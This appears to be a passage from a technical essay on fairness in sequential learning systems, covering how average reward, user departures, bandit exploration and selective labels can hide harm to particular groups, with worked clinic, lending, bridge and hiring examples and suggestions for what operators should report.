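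Discounting has the opposite fault, because it can give later users almost no weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first thousand users carry 99.996% of the weight. The policy that fails its first million users scores almost 0 out of 100, while a policy that serves the first thousand perfectly and fails everyone afterwards scores 99.996. With $\gamma = 0.999999$, the first million users carry about 63% of the weight. Dewanto and Gallagher note that the problem sometimes determines the discount factor. For example, if a programme has a 1% chance of ending after each patient, the discounted sum with $\gamma = 0.99$ equals its expected total benefit. Without such a fact, choosing a discount factor amounts to choosing how many users have a substantial effect on the score.

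### People who start apart and stay apart

Suppose 95% of a clinic's patients arrive with a mild form of a chronic illness and 5% with a severe form, and nobody ever moves from one form to the other. If one policy gives mild patients an average utility of 0.9 and severe patients 0.2, the overall average is 0.865. A policy that gives mild patients 0.87 and severe patients 0.77 has the same overall average.

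Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, study problems in which the best achievable gain can depend on the starting state and some decisions can't be undone. They argue that this describes essentially any real system with irrevocable decisions. Much of the theory assumes that no mistake is permanent. Boone and Tuynman make this assumption because a learner has to explore everywhere and shouldn't be penalized for getting stuck in a bad state. The assumption is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but it excludes treatments that do permanent damage.

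A gain-optimal policy must achieve the best possible gain from every starting state, so strictly speaking it can't sacrifice severe patients to mild ones. Yu and Heidt's basic algorithm finds such a policy. It divides the states into regions that a policy can move around in and stay within, learns the best average for each region, and computes whether to stay there or leave for a better one. It must be given in advance the possible moves between states. Yu and Heidt say its early performance can be poor, and they add two variants that do better early on.

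A policy that only comes close to the best overall average does not protect the severe patients, because the whole shortfall could fall on them.

Reporting the average by starting state would reveal this loss, but it could miss groups that separate later. Suppose that all patients start in the same state, and that treatment leaves 95% of them permanently at 0.9 and 5% permanently at 0.2. The expected long-run average is 0.865, and splitting it by starting state changes nothing because there is only one. The clinic would also have to report where its patients ended up.

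Sometimes the starting state stops mattering. By a standard theorem about Markov chains, if people can get from any credit score to any other and don't move through the scores in a fixed cycle, the distribution of scores eventually settles to the same pattern wherever people began. In *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, Rateike, Valera and Forré (2023) use this theorem to search for lending policies under which two groups' scores settle into a pattern the policymaker considers fair, such as equal distributions.

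The theorem applies to each group separately. People's scores may change while their group doesn't, so two groups can settle at different levels unless the policy prevents it. Settling may also take too long to help anyone. If people in a bad state have a 0.1% chance of leaving it each month, it still counts in the theory as a state they can leave, but they stay there for 1,000 months on average, or about 83 years.

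### People who leave

Suppose 95% of a service's users get a utility of 0.9 and 5% get 0.2. The average is again 0.865. If the 5% leave, the average over current users rises to 0.9, although nobody is served better. To measure how the original users fared, we have to keep those who left in the calculation and decide what utility to assign them after they leave.

| Who counts | Average before | Average after the 5% leave |
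|---|---|---|
| Current users only | 0.865 | 0.900 |
| Original users, leavers get 0 | 0.865 | 0.855 |
| Original users, leavers get 0.2 elsewhere | 0.865 | 0.865 |
| Original users, leavers get 0.5 elsewhere | 0.865 | 0.880 |

Counting leavers as zero is a convention that understates the outcome for people who found something better and may overstate it for people who gave up on medical care altogether.

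When a service retrains on data from its remaining users, departures can lead to more departures. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) models this process in rounds. Each round, a group keeps a fraction of its users that depends on how badly the system served them, and a fixed number of new users join. The system then retrains to minimize average loss across its current users.

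In one example from Hashimoto and colleagues, one group of users wants the system to output −1 and another wants 1. Each user's loss is the squared distance between the output and what they wanted, so the average loss is lowest when the output is the mean of what current users want. With equal groups, the system outputs 0 and everyone's loss is 1. If the second group's share rises to 55%, the output moves to 0.1, so that group's loss falls to 0.81 and the other's rises to 1.21. Hashimoto and colleagues assume that a group with loss $x$ keeps a fraction $e^{-x}$ of its users, so the larger group keeps about 44% and the smaller about 30%. They prove that under this assumption the equal split is unstable, so a small chance imbalance keeps growing.

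The average improves throughout. By the time the larger group makes up 90% of users, the average loss has fallen from 1 to 0.36, but the smaller group's loss has risen from 1 to 3.24.

In a simulated classification task, one rule could serve both groups well, but the best rule for either group alone was right only half the time for the other. A model retrained to minimize average loss started out accurate for both groups. In most runs, its accuracy for the group that became the minority fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. A method that gives extra weight to badly served users, without using their group membership, kept accuracy at about 80%.

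Hashimoto and colleagues also asked paid online workers to copy out tweets using an autocomplete system. Some workers got tweets in African-American English and others in standard American English. The reweighting method raised the estimated retention rate from 0.70 to 0.85 for the African-American English tweets, while satisfaction and retention fell only slightly for the standard American English tweets. This is better evidence than a pure simulation, but the study measured retention by whether workers said they would keep using the system. The changes in group size over time came from a model that used those answers.

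*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Tekin and colleagues, 2019) examines whether fairness rules prevent this spiral. In its model, a group that gains $\beta$ new users per round and keeps a fraction $\pi$ of its existing ones settles at $\beta/(1-\pi)$ users. If two groups each gain 100 users per round, but the service keeps 90% of one and 60% of the other, they settle at 1,000 and 250 users, a fourfold difference.

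Zhang and colleagues test rules that a decision-maker applies separately in each round, such as using the same threshold for both groups or giving both the same rate of positive decisions. When people leave because of errors, these rules don't stop the imbalance between the groups from growing. Requiring equal error rates keeps the groups' shares in line with their arrivals, because both groups then have equal reason to leave. If people leave for a different reason, a different rule is needed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the reason is often unknown, and their real dataset contains no departures, so they had to add departures by assumption.

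Stable shares don't always mean that the smaller group is served well, either. In the example with 100 arrivals per round, the service could equalize the groups by keeping only 60% of each. Both would settle at 250 users, and nobody in the smaller group would be better off.

Departures can also hurt the people who stay. *Policy Design for Two-sided Platforms with Participation Dynamics* (Kiyohara, Yao and Dean, 2025) models a video platform where good videos attract viewers and viewers attract creators. In one simulation, a greedy policy, which shows each viewer whatever they would like most today, concentrated attention on a few kinds of creator. The others cut back or left, and viewers eventually did worse than if the platform had chosen creators at random.

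They split the greedy policy's regret into two parts. "Policy regret" is the loss from not making the best immediate choice for the people now on the platform, and the greedy policy has none. "Population regret" is the loss from having a worse population than the best policy would have built. Calculating regret visit by visit against the best immediate choice would capture only policy regret, so the greedy policy would look perfect. In their linear model, greedy choices are guaranteed to be best only if growth in each group of creators benefits viewers equally.

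### When a fairness rule helps later

A rule that looks fair in every round can still produce very unequal totals. *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bank that approves loans in two rounds.

| | Blue group | Red group |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 0 of 1 approved | 0 of 100 approved |
| Second round | 100 of 100 approved | 1 of 1 approved |
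| Both rounds | 100 of 101 approved | 1 of 101 approved |

The two groups have equal approval rates in each round, so the gaps add up to zero. But over both rounds, the bank has approved 99% of blue applicants and 1% of red applicants. Xu and colleagues therefore divide total approvals over time by total applications. This measures the overall gap, but people who have given up applying appear in neither total.

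*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) simulates a lender with 12,000 men and 12,000 women as potential customers. Borrowers who repay become wealthier, and people apply more often when their group is wealthier or has recently had loans approved. One version of the lender had to approve creditworthy men and women at equal rates. It soon reduced the gap in approval rates to 0.01, and the rule then stopped affecting its choices.

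Men started out wealthier than women and applied more, and they ended up with four times as many loans per person. The share of women who received a loan in a given period peaked at around 5–7%, then fell to 1.8%. The final wealth gap was about 1,087, not much smaller than the 1,181 under a lender that only maximized profit. Across the three versions of this approach that Palit and colleagues tried, 15–26% of each group never received a loan.

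Another lender was penalized for the wealth gap itself. It lent to nearly everyone and ended with a gap of about 47, while earning two-thirds as much as the profit-maximizing lender. This large improvement depended on the lender's exact objective and learning algorithm. When the lender instead aimed to raise the poorer group's average wealth, the gap ended at about 3,082, with women's wealth growing roughly ten times as fast as men's. The penalty on the gap also worked much less well with a learning algorithm that didn't account for how people would respond to its decisions.

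The simulator also favours generous lending, because borrowers who default lose nothing. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier work in which default lowers a borrower's credit score. In that setting, a rule that leads to more loans for people who are unlikely to repay can leave their group worse off than before.

Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, measure how much each group's qualifications, such as creditworthiness, improve in total under a policy. They separate the policy's direct effect on this improvement from its delayed effect through people's later circumstances. Their analysis suggests that a rule about how much people benefit from each decision can be compatible with equal improvement over time, so the earlier results don't mean that fairness now must conflict with fairness later.

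Equal improvement may still be too weak a goal. If one group starts with an average credit score of 600 and the other with 700, and both gain 50 points, the gap between them is still 100 points. Under Rateike and colleagues' goal of equal distributions, the lender would have to close that gap.

### What to report beside the average

The operator of a service should report separately on its original users. It can fix the list of users at launch and keep all of them in the denominator, whether or not they stay. It can then report how many users in each group remain, along with two averages of utility: one that counts leavers as zero, and one that uses the best available estimate of what they get elsewhere. It can treat the people who join each month as a new cohort, so that someone who joins in March and leaves in April still counts. A lender should include everyone eligible to apply in its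 cohort, even though it has no repayment data for the people it turned down.

When people's circumstances change slowly or not at all, an evaluation should report the average for each starting state and the number of people who started there. The number of people who ended up in a state they can't leave, or hadn't left after a stated time, is also useful. For the clinic, counting the patients who stay in poor health for five years is more useful than proving whether recovery is possible in principle.

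For the transition period, the operator can report how long results took to level off, how much reward people lost in the meantime, and how many people shared the loss. The operator should report losses and gains separately, because one group's early gains don't make up for another group's losses. Some projects never get past this period. If a trial will enrol only 500 patients, the relevant average is over those 500, all weighted equally.

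## Finding who bears the cost of exploration

A learner that minimizes total regret explores on the people who lose least from exploration. One group can then undergo almost all the exploration while another benefits from the results.

### Why the exploring falls on one group

Baek and Farias study the problem with a model they call the grouped bandit. Each group has its own list of available actions, and some actions are on several lists. An action has the same average reward for everyone who can take it, so what the learner finds out about it from one group also applies to the other groups that share it.

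The paper's main example has two groups of equal size and three actions, which we can think of as treatments at a clinic. Group A can take treatment 1 or 2, and group B can take treatment 1 or 3. The average rewards for treatments 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 0.5 and 0.7, and individual results vary around them with a variance of 1. Treatment 1 is the worse option for both groups, but the clinic has to try it on some patients to find that out. Patients who get it lose an average of 0.5 if they are in group A and 0.7 if they are in group B.

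The result by Lai and Robbins also gives a rough minimum for the number of trials the clinic needs. With a variance of 1, any learner that does reasonably well on every problem must try a worse action at least about $2\log T/\Delta^2$ times over a long run, where $\Delta$ is the gap between that action and the group's best one. Each of these trials loses $\Delta$ on average, so the group's regret is at least about $2\log T/\Delta$.

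If the clinic served only A, it would need about $8\log T$ trials and A would lose $4\log T$. If it served only B, it would need about $4.1\log T$ trials and B would lose about $2.86\log T$.

When the clinic serves both groups, $8\log T$ trials are enough for everyone. The total loss is $4\log T$ if A's patients undergo all of them and $5.6\log T$ if B's patients do, so a learner that minimizes total loss runs the trials on A's patients.

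| Group | Regret if served alone | Regret when served together | Gain from sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4\log T$ | $4\log T$ | 0 |
| B | $2.86\log T$ | 0 | $2.86\log T$ |
| Both | $6.86\log T$ | $4\log T$ | $2.86\log T$ |

With a million visits, $\log T$ is about 13.8. About 110 of A's patients get treatment 1 and lose a total of 55, while B avoids a loss of about 39. The zero for B means only that its regret grows more slowly than $\log T$, and a few of B's patients still get treatment 1 early on.

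Baek and Farias prove a general version of this in their Theorem 1. They call a learner regret-optimal if no other learner that does reasonably well on every problem has lower total regret, relative to $\log T$, as $T$ grows. If one group's best available reward is lower than every other group's, that group gains nothing from sharing data under any regret-optimal learner, again relative to $\log T$.

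To see why, take any action that is worse than this group's best one. It is also worse than the best action of every other group that can take it, because their best rewards are higher. Since this group has the lowest best reward, it has the smallest gap between its best reward and the action's reward. It therefore needs the most trials to rule the action out, but loses the least on each one. Total loss is lowest when this group does all the trials, and it does as many as it would have needed alone. By the same reasoning, the group with the highest best reward loses nothing, at this scale, from learning about any action it shares.

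Baek and Farias call this outcome perverse, since the group with the poorest options gains nothing while the group with the best options gains most. But A is no worse off than it would have been alone. Before anyone knows how good treatment 1 is, A's patients also have the most to gain from trying it, because it only has to beat 0.5. The remaining complaint is that B benefits greatly from A's trials and contributes almost nothing. One answer is Baek and Farias's Nash solution, which divides the exploration so that both groups gain.

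A group can have a gain of zero without taking on another group's exploration. Suppose treatment 1 had an average reward of 0.6. It would then be the best treatment for A, so A's patients would get it anyway, and B could learn from their results without making A worse off. A would still gain nothing, because the only treatment it has to rule out is treatment 2, which B's patients can't take.

### How an ordinary algorithm does this

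This can happen without the clinic intending it. Baek and Farias prove that KL-UCB, a standard bandit algorithm, is regret-optimal in their model, even though it contains no instruction to favour one group. It picks the available action with the highest upper confidence bound, which is the action's average result so far plus a bonus for uncertainty. After $n$ trials of an action in $t$ rounds, the bonus is roughly $\sqrt{2\log t/n}$, so it shrinks with every trial and grows very slowly between trials.

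Suppose the clinic already knows the value of treatments 2 and 3. It gives treatment 1 to a patient from A whenever that treatment's bound is above 0.5, and to a patient from B only when the bound is above 0.7. Each time the bound rises above 0.5, the next patient from A gets treatment 1 and the bound falls again, so it almost never reaches 0.7. In Baek and Farias's simulation of 3,000 visits, averaged over 500 runs, B's regret stayed almost constant after about the first 200 visits.

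The group that does the exploring doesn't have to be small. Theorem 1 depends on each group's best reward, not its share, and in the clinic example A is half of the patients. If A were 99% of patients, its total regret over a million visits would still be about 55, or 0.00006 per visit by A's patients. If A were 1%, the same total would be 0.0055 per visit by A's patients.

A very small group may escape part of the burden at first because too few of its members have arrived. A group that makes up 1% of patients accounts for only about ten of the first 1,000 visits. By then, KL-UCB needs about 28 trials of treatment 1 to stop giving it to B's patients, so most of those trials would have to be on B's patients. An auditor who checks only minorities could therefore miss the group that is doing most of the exploring.

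### When the majority's data hurts a minority

Sharing a learner does not harm A at the clinic. Raghavan and colleagues show that it can hurt a minority in a different case, which involves driving directions.

Everyone is travelling to the same place and has to cross one of two bridges. The majority, 95% of users, can reach only the top bridge. Of the 5% in the minority, 95% can reach only the bottom bridge and 5% can reach either. So only 0.25% of all users have a choice. The average reward is 0.5 on the better bridge and $1/\sqrt{T}$ lower on the other. Each bridge has the same average reward for everyone who crosses it, so the groups' interests don't conflict.

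The learner is LinUCB, a standard algorithm for contextual bandits that also adds a bonus for uncertainty. Here it keeps one bound for each bridge. With a million visits, the bridges differ by 0.001. If the learner sends everyone with a choice over the bottom bridge, that bridge gets about 50,000 crossings and the top bridge gets 950,000. With the smallest bonus that the theorem allows, the bonus is then about 0.033 for the bottom bridge and 0.008 for the top. The gap between the bonuses is about 25 times the real difference between the bridges, so the learner keeps choosing the bottom bridge because it has less data about that one.

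If the same algorithm served only the minority, it would have far more data about the bottom bridge and would send people who can use either bridge across the top one. Whether the majority's presence helps or hurts the minority therefore depends on which bridge is better.

| | Minority's regret if served alone | Minority's regret with the majority present |
|---|---|---|
| Top bridge better | Constant | Order $\sqrt{T}$ |
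| Bottom bridge better | Order $\sqrt{T}$ | Constant |

Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can get the better result in both cases. A difference of $1/\sqrt{T}$ is too small to detect reliably from $T$ visits. If each bridge is equally likely to be the better one, every algorithm has expected minority regret of at least order $\sqrt{T}$.

This also means that LinUCB's constant regret is due to luck. The algorithm has no information about which bridge is better, and it favors the less-used one, which happens to be the better one here. If the two cases are equally likely, the minority should expect regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ with or without the majority. The majority's presence can make the minority worse off, but in this example the minority would have had no reason to predict that.

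The amounts are also small. With a million visits, about 2,500 users have a choice and each loses at most 0.001, for a total of at most 2.5. If one unit of reward were an hour of travel time, nobody would lose more than 3.6 seconds. The total could not reach 100 until there were 1.6 billion visits, and each of the 4 million users with a choice would then lose at most 0.000025. "Order $\sqrt{T}$" describes how the loss grows with the number of visits, $T$. Someone who took $\sqrt{T}$ as the loss itself, which would be 1,000 for a million visits, would overestimate the harm by a factor of at least 400.

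### Whether the bridge case matters

Baek and Farias call the bridge example "somewhat pathological". The gap between the bridges shrinks as the horizon $T$ grows. If we instead fix the gap and let $T$ grow with the majority present, people who have no choice of bridge keep crossing both, so the learner eventually finds out which is better without exploring. The minority's regret divided by $\log T$ then goes to zero.

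Without the majority, only the few people with a choice could test the top bridge. If the bottom bridge were better, their regret would keep growing with $\log T$. Measured by regret, the majority's presence can only help.

Baek and Farias are right about the limit, but it can take a very long time to approach. If the gap is fixed at 0.001 and the top bridge is better, then by a rough calculation with the same bonus formula, LinUCB would keep sending people over the bottom bridge until about a billion visits. By then, 2.5 million people would have lost 0.001 each, or 2,500 in total. Dividing by $\log T$ makes this loss vanish as $T$ grows, for the same reason that early harm drops out of a long-run average, but the people who crossed the bottom bridge still lost the time.

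The finite calculation is the relevant one for judging a service with a known number of users. It also explains why the harm per person stays small in this example. If one bridge were much better, the learner would soon detect the difference and the effect would end. The effect therefore matters most when even a small difference in reward is serious, such as a difference of 0.001 in the risk of death.

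### When varied data removes the effect

The bridge example requires that most people have no choice and that each crossing provides information about only one bridge. If travel time instead depends on a route's length, traffic lights and hills, which vary from trip to trip, then every trip provides information about all the routes, no matter who makes it.

Raghavan and colleagues prove a result for this kind of setting. They describe each available action by a list of features, assume the expected reward is a weighted sum of those features, and add independent random variation to every feature of every action. They use a greedy learner, which always picks the action that currently looks best, never explores deliberately, and updates its estimates in batches.

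With enough variation, the greedy learner gives the minority nearly as little regret as any algorithm could, whether that algorithm served the minority alone or everyone together. Raghavan and colleagues average this regret over a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown weights. The greedy learner's ordinary choices supply enough data to imitate what the other algorithm would have seen. For example, if a trip's features are halfway between those of two earlier trips, its expected reward is the average of theirs, so the learner doesn't need to try it.

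"Close" overstates the guarantee, which allows the greedy learner's minority regret to be larger by a factor that grows as the variation in the features shrinks. If the features vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, this factor is at least of order 100, before counting logarithmic terms. A guarantee this loose can't rule out moderate harm to a small group over a realistic number of visits.

The kind of variation matters too. In *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits*, a later version of the work, Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2020) also consider variation that changes every action's features by the same amount, which leaves the differences between the actions unchanged. They prove that every algorithm then has worst-case regret of at least about order $\sqrt{T}$, even if the variation is large. The greedy learner still does nearly as well as any other algorithm.

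A greedy learner spares people deliberate exploration, but it often fails. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) work out exactly when it succeeds, for any finite set of possible reward patterns. The learner can get stuck on a worse action if the rewards from that action match a possible pattern in which the action is best. More data about the action then only reinforces the mistake.

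Research shows that, without contexts, a greedy learner fails on almost all problems of several standard types. When rewards are weighted sums of features, it succeeds if the contexts are varied enough but may fail if they vary in only a few directions. If the learner knows only that similar contexts and actions have similar rewards, it fails on almost all problems even with contexts. So an operator who wants to rely on varied data needs to check that the data varies within the small group and that a formula fitted to the majority also describes the small group's rewards.

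### Free riding

The clinic assigns treatments, so B's patients benefit from A's trials without choosing to. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2018) studies people who make their own choices and can watch one another, such as diners who read restaurant reviews. Someone who learns alone can't avoid regret that grows logarithmically, but a free rider who watches that person can keep their own regret below a fixed constant.

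This works because the person who learns alone has to keep sampling every option. If there are enough of these samples, a free rider who uses them makes mistakes so rarely that the free rider's total expected loss is finite.

The free rider may not need to see the results. If the person they watch uses a standard UCB algorithm, the free rider can pick whichever option that person has picked most often. A pharmaceutical company that kept its trial results secret but disclosed which compounds it was still testing could therefore give its rivals much of the information they needed.

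Copying is less safe if the person being copied sometimes behaves erratically. Jung and colleagues describe a learner that occasionally spends a long stretch choosing the option that looks worst. Its expected regret still grows only logarithmically because these stretches are so rare, but someone who copies its most frequent choice no longer has constant regret.

Free riding is also harder when people want different things. A diner who sees a stranger return to a noisy restaurant can't tell whether the stranger likes noise or puts up with it for the food. Jung and colleagues prove that a free rider may need to know both other people's characteristics and their results. Their proof that free riding can succeed also requires the free rider's characteristics to be a weighted combination of other people's, with weights that aren't too large. A minority with a need that nobody else shares may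 have to do its own exploring, however much data the majority provides.

If everyone waits for somebody else to explore, nobody learns anything. Barnea, Schlisselberg and Mansour (2026), in *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents*, design a scheme that prevents this when the same participants return over many rounds. It relies only on how participants share information, without payments, and makes exploring together a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no participant can do better by changing only their own behaviour. At a clinic where patients don't choose their treatments, the operator has to decide how to divide the burden of exploration among them.

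### Comparing each group with being served alone

An auditor can find out who bears the cost of exploration by calculating each group's gain from sharing, as in the clinic example. Both regret figures must cover the same number of visits from the group.

Judging harm by group regret alone can be misleading. At the clinic, A would have had the same regret of $4\log T$ alone, so sharing didn't cause it. Sharing changed only B's regret. In the bridge example, the majority can't have any regret because it has no choice, so comparing the two groups' regret doesn't show whether the majority's presence hurt the minority.

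The same exploratory action can harm one group more than another, so counting how often each group gets it isn't enough either. If the clinic divided the trials of treatment 1 equally between the groups, each of B's patients who got it would lose 0.7 and each of A's would lose 0.5. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026), a study of recommender systems, found that pushing novelty equally hard on everyone can harm some users more than others.

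For a long run with a reward variance of 1, the served-alone regret is the sum of $2\log T/\Delta$ over the group's worse actions. For a realistic number of visits, simulation is more useful. The auditor can build a model of the rewards, then run the learner many times on the whole population and many times on one group's arrivals alone. Baek and Farias did this for their example with 3,000 visits. They leave a formal version for finite horizons to future work, because it is often hard to prove exactly how well a group could have done alone.

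The auditor also has to choose which learner serves the group alone. Raghavan and colleagues use the same algorithm in both calculations, which isolates the effect of sharing. Baek and Farias compare against the best possible learner, which is a stricter test because it also counts losses from a poor choice of algorithm. The bridge example is a reason to repeat the simulation under every plausible ranking of the actions, since whether the group gains or loses from sharing can depend on a difference too small to measure.

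How much a group should gain from pooling results depends on how many options it shares with other groups. *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits* (Blanchard and Goyal, 2025) analyses groups that each choose among a set of options and pool their results. If the groups have no options in common, pooling can't help any of them. If they all have the same options, spreading the exploration evenly can reduce the worst-case regret of the worst-off group by a factor equal to the square root of the number of groups, so with 25 groups it can fall to a fifth. A gain of zero is therefore unsurprising for a group whose options are unique, but if 25 groups have identical options and one of them gains nothing, the auditor should check whether it is exploring for the others.

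Some designers build the comparison into the algorithm. *Learning with Limited Shared Information in Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit* (2025) presents a method that keeps each participant's regret no higher than it would be if they ran a UCB algorithm alone. This protects participants from being worse off, but it doesn't guarantee them a fair share of the benefit. A's outcome at the clinic would meet this standard with a gain of zero. Baek and Farias note that in models where people have individual characteristics, a regret-optimal learner may leave a group with more regret than it would have had alone.

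For a very small group, a learner that serves only that group can be a low standard of comparison, because the group supplies so little data that almost any shared learner would do better. The shared learner could still give most of the group's members the wrong action. The auditor should therefore also report the group's loss per visit compared with its best available action.

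## Detecting groups the learner has stopped learning about

At the clinic, the learner did almost all its exploration on group A. Too little exploration can also harm a group, because a learner that stops trying an action after a few unlucky results gets no new results that could correct its estimate of that action.

The risk is greatest when the learner sees an outcome after only one of its two possible decisions. Researchers call this one-sided feedback, or the selective labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) gives lending, bail and hiring as examples. A bank that turns away someone who would have repaid never learns that it made a mistake.

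### How a few bad results can exclude a group

Suppose doctors know that an existing treatment succeeds 50% of the time. A new treatment succeeds 60% of the time in each of 1,000 groups, but nobody knows this yet. The learner keeps a separate record for each group. It tries the new treatment on three members of each group and from then on uses whichever treatment has the higher success rate.

The chance of three failures in a group is $0.4^3$, or 6.4%. In about 64 of the 1,000 groups, the learner will estimate a success rate of 0% and never use the new treatment again. One success in three trials gives an estimate of 33%, which is also below 50%, so the learner stops using the treatment in about 288 more groups after the third trial.

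| Successes in three trials | Groups (of 1,000) | Estimated success rate | Treatment used next | True loss per visit | Loss according to the learner's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 0% | Existing | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 288 | 33% | Existing | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 432 | 67% | New | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 216 | 100% | New | 0 | 0 |

The learner can also stop using the new treatment in groups that start well, if a later run of failures takes the treatment's average below 50%. This eventually happens to about 235 more groups, assuming the learner keeps using the new treatment when the two are tied. In the long run, about 587 of the 1,000 groups are stuck with the worse treatment. Overestimates don't last, because the learner keeps using a treatment it overestimates and the results bring the estimate down.

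Slivkins and colleagues call an action like the existing treatment a "decoy". If a greedy learner gets stuck on a decoy with probability $p$ and then loses $\Delta$ per visit, its expected regret after $t$ visits is at least $(t-T_0)\,p\,\Delta$, where $T_0$ is the number of initial trials. Here the groups with three failures alone add 0.0064 to regret per visit, averaged over all groups.

Results can vary greatly from one run to the next. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) gives an example in which a greedy learner makes no mistakes after its initial trials in 81% of runs, but fails to find the best action in at least 1% of them.

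A learner that plans ahead can also stop accepting people permanently. In Wei's model, a decision-maker earns $1-c$ from accepting someone who succeeds, loses $c$ from accepting someone who fails, and gets 0 from a rejection. Wei proves that the policy with the highest discounted utility stops accepting people once the evidence is bad enough, and never starts again because rejections produce no new evidence. With $c = 0.5$, a discount factor of 0.99 and no initial opinion about the success rate, this policy stops after three straight failures, as the greedy learner does. After one success in three, it is more willing than the greedy learner to keep accepting people.

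Wei proves that if the objective is instead long-run average utility, an optimal policy always keeps some chance of accepting people, however bad the results so far. Early losses don't affect the long-run average, which is useful here because a finite number of failed trials won't lower the score, while wrongly rejecting a group forever will.

### A hiring market that stops learning

Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, show how a hiring market can exclude a minority even though no employer is prejudiced. In their model, firms take turns to hire one worker each. Every firm chooses from a fixed number of candidates from each of two groups. It can see a candidate's characteristics, such as exam results and recommendation letters, but it learns the candidate's skill only by hiring them. The skill of candidate $i$ from group $g$ is

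$$y_i = x_i^{\top}\theta_g + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $x_i$ lists the candidate's characteristics, $\theta_g$ gives the weight of each characteristic for that group, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part nobody can predict.

Firms don't know the weights, so they share the records of everyone hired so far and estimate each group's weights from that group's records alone. Separate estimates are reasonable if, for example, the two groups have different customs for writing recommendation letters. After an initial phase with a set number of hires from each group, every firm hires the candidate with the highest predicted skill, so together the firms behave like a greedy learner.

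For most of their results, Komiyama and Noda assume that the groups have identical characteristics and that these relate to skill in the same way, so any lasting difference in hiring must come from the learning process. If the firms knew that the groups were alike, they could avoid the problem by pooling the records. The other main assumption is that characteristics follow a normal distribution, so candidates differ from round to round.

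Komiyama and Noda call it "perpetual underestimation" when no firm hires from a group again after the initial phase. With one candidate from each group per round, they prove that regret after $N$ hires is at most of order $\sqrt{N}$, up to logarithmic factors. An underestimated minority candidate is sometimes hired over a weak majority candidate, which gives the firms new data. This happens less often when candidates are similar. Other things equal, the bound is about 50 times higher if the average characteristic is 3 standard deviations above zero than if it is 1.5.

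A larger majority makes it much harder for the minority candidate to get that chance. Ten majority candidates are all below average only once in 1,024 rounds. Komiyama and Noda prove that, with one minority candidate and more than $\log_2 N$ majority candidates per round, the probability of perpetual underestimation shrinks very slowly, if at all, as $N$ grows. Expected regret then grows linearly with $N$, apart from logarithmic factors.

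The required number of majority candidates is about 10 for 1,000 rounds and 20 for a million. Komiyama and Noda call this imbalance small, which it is compared with the number of rounds, but ten to one would be large in most labour markets. The proof also covers only one characteristic.

The simulations used two minority candidates per round and 2, 10, 30 or 100 majority candidates, with 4,000 runs of 1,000 rounds each. Perpetual underestimation was rare when the groups were equal in size and became more frequent as the majority grew.

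When the groups are alike, perpetual underestimation and linear regret imply each other in this model. With ten majority and two minority candidates, the best candidate comes from the minority in one-sixth of rounds. Firms that never hire from the minority choose wrongly in all of those rounds, so their losses grow in proportion to the number of rounds. This reasoning can fail when the groups differ, because if the best candidate never comes from one group, firms can ignore that group and still have zero regret.

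### Subsidies and interview quotas

As a first remedy, Komiyama and Noda test a subsidy equal to the uncertainty bonus that an upper-confidence-bound algorithm would add to the hired candidate's predicted skill. This gives firms a reason to hire from a group with few records. Regret and the total subsidy both grow no faster than about $\sqrt{N}$, but the payments never end.

A second version, the hybrid mechanism, stops paying once this bonus falls below a threshold. By then, the firms know enough that ordinary variation among candidates keeps them learning. Regret still grows no faster than about $\sqrt{N}$, while the total subsidy stays constant apart from logarithmic factors. In the simulations, the hybrid mechanism cost much less than the permanent subsidy, had somewhat lower regret, and produced no cases of perpetual underestimation.

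A longer initial phase also helps, but it took at least 50 initial hires to make much difference, and phases of 20 or more already cost more than the hybrid subsidy. For this comparison, Komiyama and Noda used a cheaper form of the subsidy that pays only enough to change a firm's choice. They acknowledge that this amount is hard to calculate in practice, because the government would need to know the characteristics of rejected candidates.

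They also examine the Rooney Rule, an interview quota that began in American football. In their version, each firm interviews two finalists, one from each group, and learns something new about both. If interviews are informative enough, an underestimated finalist sometimes gets the job, and learning continues.

However, regret still grows linearly under a permanent Rooney Rule. When the majority has many more candidates, its second-best candidate is often better than the best minority candidate but can't get an interview. The resulting loss would continue even if firms knew everything about how to predict skill. In the simulations, the permanent rule had higher regret than no intervention. Ending the rule after 100 rounds led to lower regret and fairer hiring.

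Regret grows linearly without intervention because firms learn too little about the minority, but it also grows linearly under the permanent quota because firms have to pass over candidates they already know to be better. Linear regret therefore doesn't prove that a group has been shut out, so an auditor needs to look at who gets hired as well as at total regret.

### Why the operator may not see the regret

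In the treatment example, the exclusion does increase true regret. The excluded groups lose 0.1 on every visit forever, so total regret grows linearly, although for a single small group it could stay below a theoretical cap for a long time. But calculating true regret requires the success rate of the treatment that the learner has stopped using.

An operator could instead calculate regret from the learner's own estimates, but for a greedy learner that regret is always zero, because the learner always chooses the action with the highest estimate. In the 352 groups for which the learner drops the new treatment after three trials, the treatment's estimated success rate averages 27%, less than half the true rate. If each of these groups makes another 1,000 visits, they lose about 35,200 successes in total, none of which appear in the operator's regret report.

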